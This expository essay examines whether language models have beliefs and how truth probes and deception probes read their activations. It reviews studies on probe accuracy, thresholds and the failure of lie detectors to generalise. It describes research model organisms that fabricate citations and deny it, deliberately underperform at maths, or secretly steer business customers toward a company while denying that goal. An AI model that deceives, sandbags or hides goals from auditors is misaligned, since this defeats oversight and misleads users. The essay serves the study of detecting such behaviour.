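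| No attitude | A defective product, like a misprint | Making the text accurate whatever the prompt | How far pressure changes the text |

Developers can do much of the practical work on honesty without deciding whether models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that starting the system prompt with an instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12 points and Llama 2 13B's by about 9. Someone who thinks models have beliefs will say the instruction made them more willing to report those beliefs, while someone who thinks the outputs are role play will say it gave them a more honest character to play.

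The positions differ on what counts as success. If the outputs express beliefs, a developer who rewards a model for giving the same answer under pressure as in neutral conditions can get that result in two ways. The model may stop denying to customers that sunbeds cause cancer, or it may start denying it to everyone. LA-O would score very well on such a measure, because she says the same thing about her hand to everyone who asks. Developers therefore also have to check whether the neutral answers are accurate and whether training has changed them.

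On the view that a model's outputs are role play, the model can voice falsehoods and still be honest. A novelist can reasonably ask it to play a dishonest sunbed salesman and should get a convincing one. The training would have succeeded if the model played the salesman fully for the novelist and warned the customer on the website, even if both had asked it the same question.

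## What lie detectors read inside a model

The MASK method compares a model's answers across conversations. Researchers would also like to judge a single answer by looking for signs of lying in the model's activations. Most lie detectors of this kind are probes, the simple classifiers that researchers also used to read the board from Othello-GPT. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers use similar classifiers to work out from a brain scan what the brain is representing. Each point in the scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. In a model, researchers can read every activation exactly, but it is hard to know what the activations mean.

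### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at some layer, usually at the last word, where the network can draw on the whole sentence. The probe receives only these numbers and the labels, never the sentences. One simple method averages the activations for the true statements, averages those for the false ones, and treats the direction from the false average to the true average as the direction of truth. Another common method, logistic regression, computes

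P(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers set by training, and σ is a function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses only two, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The table gives invented values for eight statements and the scores from two probes that both use the method of averages. A positive score means "true".

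| Statement | Label | *h*₁, *h*₂ | Probe trained without "not" | Probe trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 3, 4 | +5 | +2 |
| Whales are mammals | true | 3, 5 | +8 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | 1, 1 | −8 | −2 |
| Whales are insects | false | 1, 2 | −5 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 1, 4 | +1 | −2 |
| Whales are not mammals | false | 1, 5 | +4 | −2 |
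| Paris is not in Japan | true | 3, 1 | −4 | +2 |
| Whales are not insects | true | 3, 2 | −1 | +2 |

In the top four rows, the true statements average (3, 4.5) and the false ones (1, 1.5). The direction from the false average to the true one is (2, 3), and with the cutoff halfway between them, the score is 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ − 13. This probe gets all four of its training statements right and all four negated statements wrong. *h*₁ tracks truth, while *h*₂ tracks whether the sentence mentions things that go together, such as Paris and France. The two match in the training statements, none of which are negated, so the probe learned a mixture of both. Over all eight statements, the averages are (3, 3) for true and (1, 3) for false. The score becomes 2*h*₁ − 4, which does not depend on *h*₂ and classifies all eight statements correctly.

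*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a truthfulness probe as a way to tell whether a model *believes* a statement. But the labels used to train the probe only record whether the statement is true. Using truth as a stand-in for belief is reasonable when the statements are simple facts that the model almost certainly has right. The training data therefore can't include the questions people would most like to ask, such as what the model thinks about a disputed point in economics.

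### Early probes and what replaced them

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a probe could identify true statements with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about common facts in *Still no lie detector for language models*, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had trained on some other negated sentences. The probe had learned something that happened to coincide with truth in the original data.

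Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to avoid labels. They looked for a feature of the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, since a believer should accept one and reject the other. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. They argued that other properties fit the pattern Burns and colleagues looked for nearly as well as truth does, such as being believed by most Westerners or being true in a particular imaginary world.

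Bürger and colleagues later dealt with negation fairly successfully. They found one direction in the activations that separates true from false statements in general, and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation, much like *h*₂ in the example. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, their classifier, using a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, classified 94% of unambiguous statements correctly.

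Properties other than negation can also coincide with truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares probes across 16 models and concludes that probes with only two options, "true" and "false", partly track such properties. A probe with a third option, for statements that are neither, did much better, and pushing activations along the direction it found changed the models' outputs. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues object in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that many of the encouraging results come from artificial datasets and may not carry over to text that a model writes itself.

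If a probe gives a statement a probability of 0.8, that figure depends partly on how the researchers trained and calibrated the probe, so even a good probe does not directly measure a model's degree of belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such figures as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a statement.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

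Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked what a probe would have to find before we could reasonably call it a belief. They proposed four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the representation mostly marks truths as true and falsehoods as false.
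- *Coherence*: it treats a claim and its negation as opposites, gives the same verdict when the wording changes, and covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Use corresponds to action guidance, and researchers test it by editing the representation and seeing what changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation. Many actual experiments have been less demanding. Marks and Tegmark, for example, edited activations and checked whether the model changed its answer when asked if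 a statement was true. This shows that the representation guides what the model says, but a Capgras patient's delusion also guides what he says. People dispute whether the delusion guides the rest of his behaviour in the way a belief would, and the umbrella test comes closer to testing that.

Coherence corresponds only partly to inferential integration. It requires the model's verdicts to fit together at one time, but it does not test whether the model can combine two facts to infer a third, as someone does when they work out from a lorry's weight and a bridge's weight limit that the lorry is too heavy to cross.

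None of the four criteria requires a representation to respond to evidence. Even an accurate representation may not change when the model receives new information. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since whoever controls a model's training data could trick it into believing nonsense by giving it good evidence. They chose truth because it is easier to check and does more to explain a model's success. They also discuss how beliefs should change during training or in a conversation, but leave open whether to add a criterion for this. A representation could therefore meet all four criteria and stay the same when a user pastes in a guidebook page saying that the museum is closed. This is a large gap because resistance to evidence is the best-known feature of delusions, but researchers could fill it by comparing the probe's readings before and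 after the model sees the page.

Accuracy and uniformity don't correspond directly to any of the three tests, but both help in thinking about delusions. Accuracy applies to a representation in general, so a false belief can still qualify if the same kind of representation is mostly right about other things. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds, because researchers couldn't do much with a representation that took a different form for every topic. If one probe reads a model's odd claim in the same way as "Paris is in France", that is some evidence that the two states are of the same kind. Defenders of the malfunction view need to show roughly the same thing about a delusion and the patient's ordinary beliefs, but clinicians can't make this comparison.

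Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria by training linear probes, with controls, on single attention heads and on the main stream of activations that passes through a model's layers. Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the criterion of use, because pushing activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions of truth that were consistent across topics, and single attention heads gave especially encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism. Someone who thinks belief requires responsiveness to evidence could accept all their results and still reject that conclusion.

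### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede doubt that the criteria are enough to identify belief. They mainly worry that a model might only *accept* claims, as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence in court. Accepted premises also affect what someone says, can concern any subject and have to fit together to some extent, so a representation of them could pass most of the same tests. In people, we distinguish acceptance from belief by changing the circumstances. If the lawyer's own money depended on whether her client was guilty, she would stop relying on her premise but keep her beliefs. Training a probe on a single list of labelled statements involves no such change.

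Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. In the work on Othello, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "my" and "your" squares. A probe for truth might similarly succeed by detecting a related concept, such as what experts widely believe. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study a model's behaviour across many realistic settings and use internal methods alongside.

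Slocum and colleagues' experiments support the worry about acceptance. Their standard truth probe classed many prompted falsehoods as true, but the models gave them up as soon as someone objected. The same experiments show how researchers can respond to this worry, which is to change the stakes and the evidence, as Friedman and Duede recommend, and read the probe each time. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside models partly because models' behaviour seemed too limited to reveal beliefs. For instance, a model's bets mean little because it can't collect its winnings. Smolin and Wilder have since found that capable models' decisions fit a single degree of belief rather well, which makes behaviour a more promising check on probes than it seemed in 2024.

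### From truth to deception

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false. To catch a lie with one, researchers would have to identify what the model asserted and check whether the probe classifies it as false. But the probe might stop working when the model lies, because an instruction to deceive may change how the model encodes truth. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares truth probes trained separately for neutral, truthful and deceptive prompts.

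A deception probe tries to detect lies directly. Researchers train it on a model's activations for replies labelled honest or deceptive, and it learns whatever separates the two sets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built a well-known version. They instructed a model to be either honest or deceptive and gave it factual statements cut off five words before the end. They trained the probe on the last few words of these fragments. The probe judges a new reply by averaging its scores over all the words. Researchers set the threshold for an alarm so that only 1% of ordinary conversations exceed it.

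In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) introduced a variant that is applied after a follow-up question. They told models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked each model whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no".

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases, and at 1% it caught only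 18.9%. Suppose a detector catches 56.8% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest replies. If it screened 1,000 replies, ten of them lies, it would catch about six of the lies and wrongly flag about 20 honest replies.

Thresholds can also be set incorrectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

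### One kind of lie and another

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, collects several kinds of lie from open models. In one part, a model must convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model trained to treat the user as a man or a woman denies knowing the user's gender. In two others, on dangerous subjects, a model gives a wrong answer about biological weapons or hacking, or claims not to know something it knows.

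*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained six kinds of probe on other examples of deception and tested them on these four parts, using Mistral Small 3.1. The average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Training a new probe on half of each part and testing it on the other half gave an average of 0.93. The activations therefore differed between lies and honest replies, but not in the way the first probes had learned from other lies.

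The strangest result was on false claims of ignorance about dangerous subjects, where an ordinary logistic probe scored about 0.14. That is far below chance, so the probe was consistently rating the lies as more honest than the honest replies. Perhaps it had learned to recognise something like misbehaviour, since a model that falsely says it can't help with a weapon is in a sense behaving better than one that truthfully says it can. Labelling errors may also have contributed, as Cooney and colleagues found some in this part of the benchmark.

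Language models that read transcripts also struggle to detect unfamiliar lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open models. On new kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat detectors that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better than the trained ones.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors: the Apollo probe, their own follow-up probe, a classifier that uses a model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. They first tested the detectors on 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, that were told to lie about trivia. All four did better on more capable models. The team then tested them on 13 "model organisms", which are models trained to have some hidden behaviour. For example, one fabricates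 academic citations and denies it, and another deliberately does badly at maths.

Cooney and colleagues scored these tests by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies, for which guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe fell from 0.85 on the instructed lies to 0.52 on the model organisms, the unrelated-questions detector from 0.85 to 0.50, and the follow-up probe from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the Apollo probe's fall came from its threshold, since its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only to 0.75. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

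In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more data and more complex probes. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and their best probes read several layers and many words at once. They tested these on seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and one of their own, after removing the written reasoning. Each model denied having various hidden goals, and the probe had to separate the false denials from the true ones. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. This is strong evidence that more varied training helps. However, a method that doesn't read activations worked about as well on the median model. It asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie.

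### What the labels assume

Every deception probe depends on someone deciding which replies were lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts a reply as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This rule assumes that the model still believed the right answer when it gave the wrong one. If it did not, the probe is trained on replies that were not lies.

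*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it surrounded the denial with stage directions about its posture and expression, as if writing a scene, so it may have been pretending rather than lying. A probe trained on many such replies might learn to detect fiction instead of deception.

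When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get any other answer from it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They suggest that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake.

Or the reply may have been a trained reflex. If developers finetune a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may do so without trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum plays dead without any idea what the fox will think. Simple instruction-following can look like deception too. When a user said that a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon and demanded a single letter, Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, an explanation that a liar would be unlikely to add.

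Finally, the detector may respond to unfamiliar text. If another system wrote all the lies in a dataset and the model itself wrote the honest replies, the lies could be less predictable to the model, and a probe could separate the two without detecting dishonesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by mixing text from both sources. *AgentDecept* illustrates that a successful probe may have little to do with the speaker's beliefs. It ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations, so whatever the probe detected was in the model that read the falsehoods, not in the agent that produced them.

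Hollinsworth and colleagues try to solve the problem by defining their target as "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing is pushing it the other way, or if the model needed to learn it to do well in training. Nearly all their training examples rely on evidence in the conversation. If a tool reports that a test failed, for instance, they take the model to believe that it failed. This assumes that the model responds to evidence, which Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria don't require. The assumption is sensible for a capable model that has just read a plain report, but the experiments on sycophancy show that it can fail when a user insists otherwise.

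Cooney and colleagues looked for better evidence that their model organisms held the hidden belief by giving them tasks that depended on it but didn't mention it. For example, they asked models trained to treat the user as a woman to translate a story about a trip to the bakery into French, where the endings of some words depend on the speaker's sex. The better of their two base models used the intended belief in 78% of such tasks, averaged over the versions trained for each sex. Another group's earlier model organism, which was supposed to believe that the user was a woman, treated the user as a man 23% of the time. These tasks test action guidance, although Cooney and colleagues don't use that term. Without such a test, researchers can't tell whether a detector that flagged nothing in the older model missed a lie or there was no lie to find.

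Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in testing lie detectors. To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers must already have some way to detect what the model believes, so they can test detectors only on models whose lies are detectable by other means. This may exclude the models they most want to catch.

The maths model shows how the circularity can affect the interpretation of results. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe scored only 0.63 on this model's denials. They argue that the probe was working and that the model may not have believed, in those conversations, that it had a hidden goal. If researchers explained every miss this way, no result could count against their detector, just as doxasticists could defend calling any delusion a belief by inventing an excusing condition. But Hollinsworth and colleagues offer independent evidence. Another tool for interpreting activations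 supported their reading, and the probe's score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

### What a detector would detect on each view

If a model's outputs express beliefs, a good lie detector detects a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. If the outputs are imaginings or acceptances, the detector picks up a departure from what the model represents as true outside the role or premise, so it can raise an alarm when nobody is lying. On Currie's view, for example, a woman with Capgras delusion who calls her husband an impostor really believes that he is her husband, although she thinks she believes otherwise. She is stating a knowing falsehood by Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, so a detector based on that definition should flag her statement, while a detector of the intent to mislead should not.

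There may be no correct detector threshold for an in-between state. The model that used the inverse-cube law in physics problems but rejected it under examination was neither plainly lying nor plainly sincere when it stated the law, so a score halfway up the scale would not indicate uncertainty about a hidden fact. If outputs express no attitude, the detector only distinguishes one kind of computation from another, though it might still be useful without a theory of what it detects.

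Cooney and colleagues draw a similar practical distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. On what they call the weak hope, detectors are one tool among many for finding bad behaviour, and it doesn't matter much if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying. This hope is compatible with any view of belief. The strong hope is that a detector could justify, with at least 95% confidence, a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal". The strong hope requires that models have beliefs and that researchers can identify them, and Cooney and colleagues consider it well out of reach of current methods.

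### Sincere falsehoods

If LA-O believes that her hand belongs to someone else, a lie detector should not react when she says so, because it is meant to test her honesty and not the facts. *True lies* (Langleben, Dattilio and Gutheil, 2006) discusses a court case that seems to illustrate this. A woman sued her former psychiatrist, alleging sexual abuse during treatment, and the psychiatrist firmly denied it. Both passed a polygraph test, which measures signs of arousal such as heart rate and sweating. Langleben and colleagues think that the patient probably had a delusion and that both women were telling the truth as they saw it.

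The case is weak evidence, because polygraphs are unreliable enough that either woman could have lied and passed, and nobody established that the abuse had not happened. But the explanation that Langleben and colleagues propose is useful whatever the facts were. They suggest that a person produces a statement in two stages, first recalling what happened and forming an account of it, partly unconsciously, and then deciding whether to give that account or replace it. A delusion affects the first stage and a lie affects the second, so a detector that responds to the second should classify a delusional statement as truthful. They also predict that when treatment succeeds, the brain activity behind a delusional statement will change from the pattern typical of truth to the pattern typical of lying. They present all this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

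Hollinsworth and colleagues created something similar in a language model. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers. When free users asked about the same goal, the model gave the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of those answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona free users meet may believe it has no such goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag its denials, although the weights contain the goal in both cases. An auditor who questioned only the free version would not discover that the model deceives business customers.

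Researchers could test a detector more directly on a model with an implanted false belief, such as the one that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F. When this model sincerely recommends 450°F, the detector should not flag the answer. If someone then persuades the model to mislead a rival baker and it recommends 350°F, the detector should flag the answer, even though 350°F is correct. A detector that tracked factual accuracy would get both cases wrong. One that only recognised instructions to deceive would get both right, so the test needs a third case in which the model receives the instruction but ignores it and recommends 450°F, which the detector should not flag.
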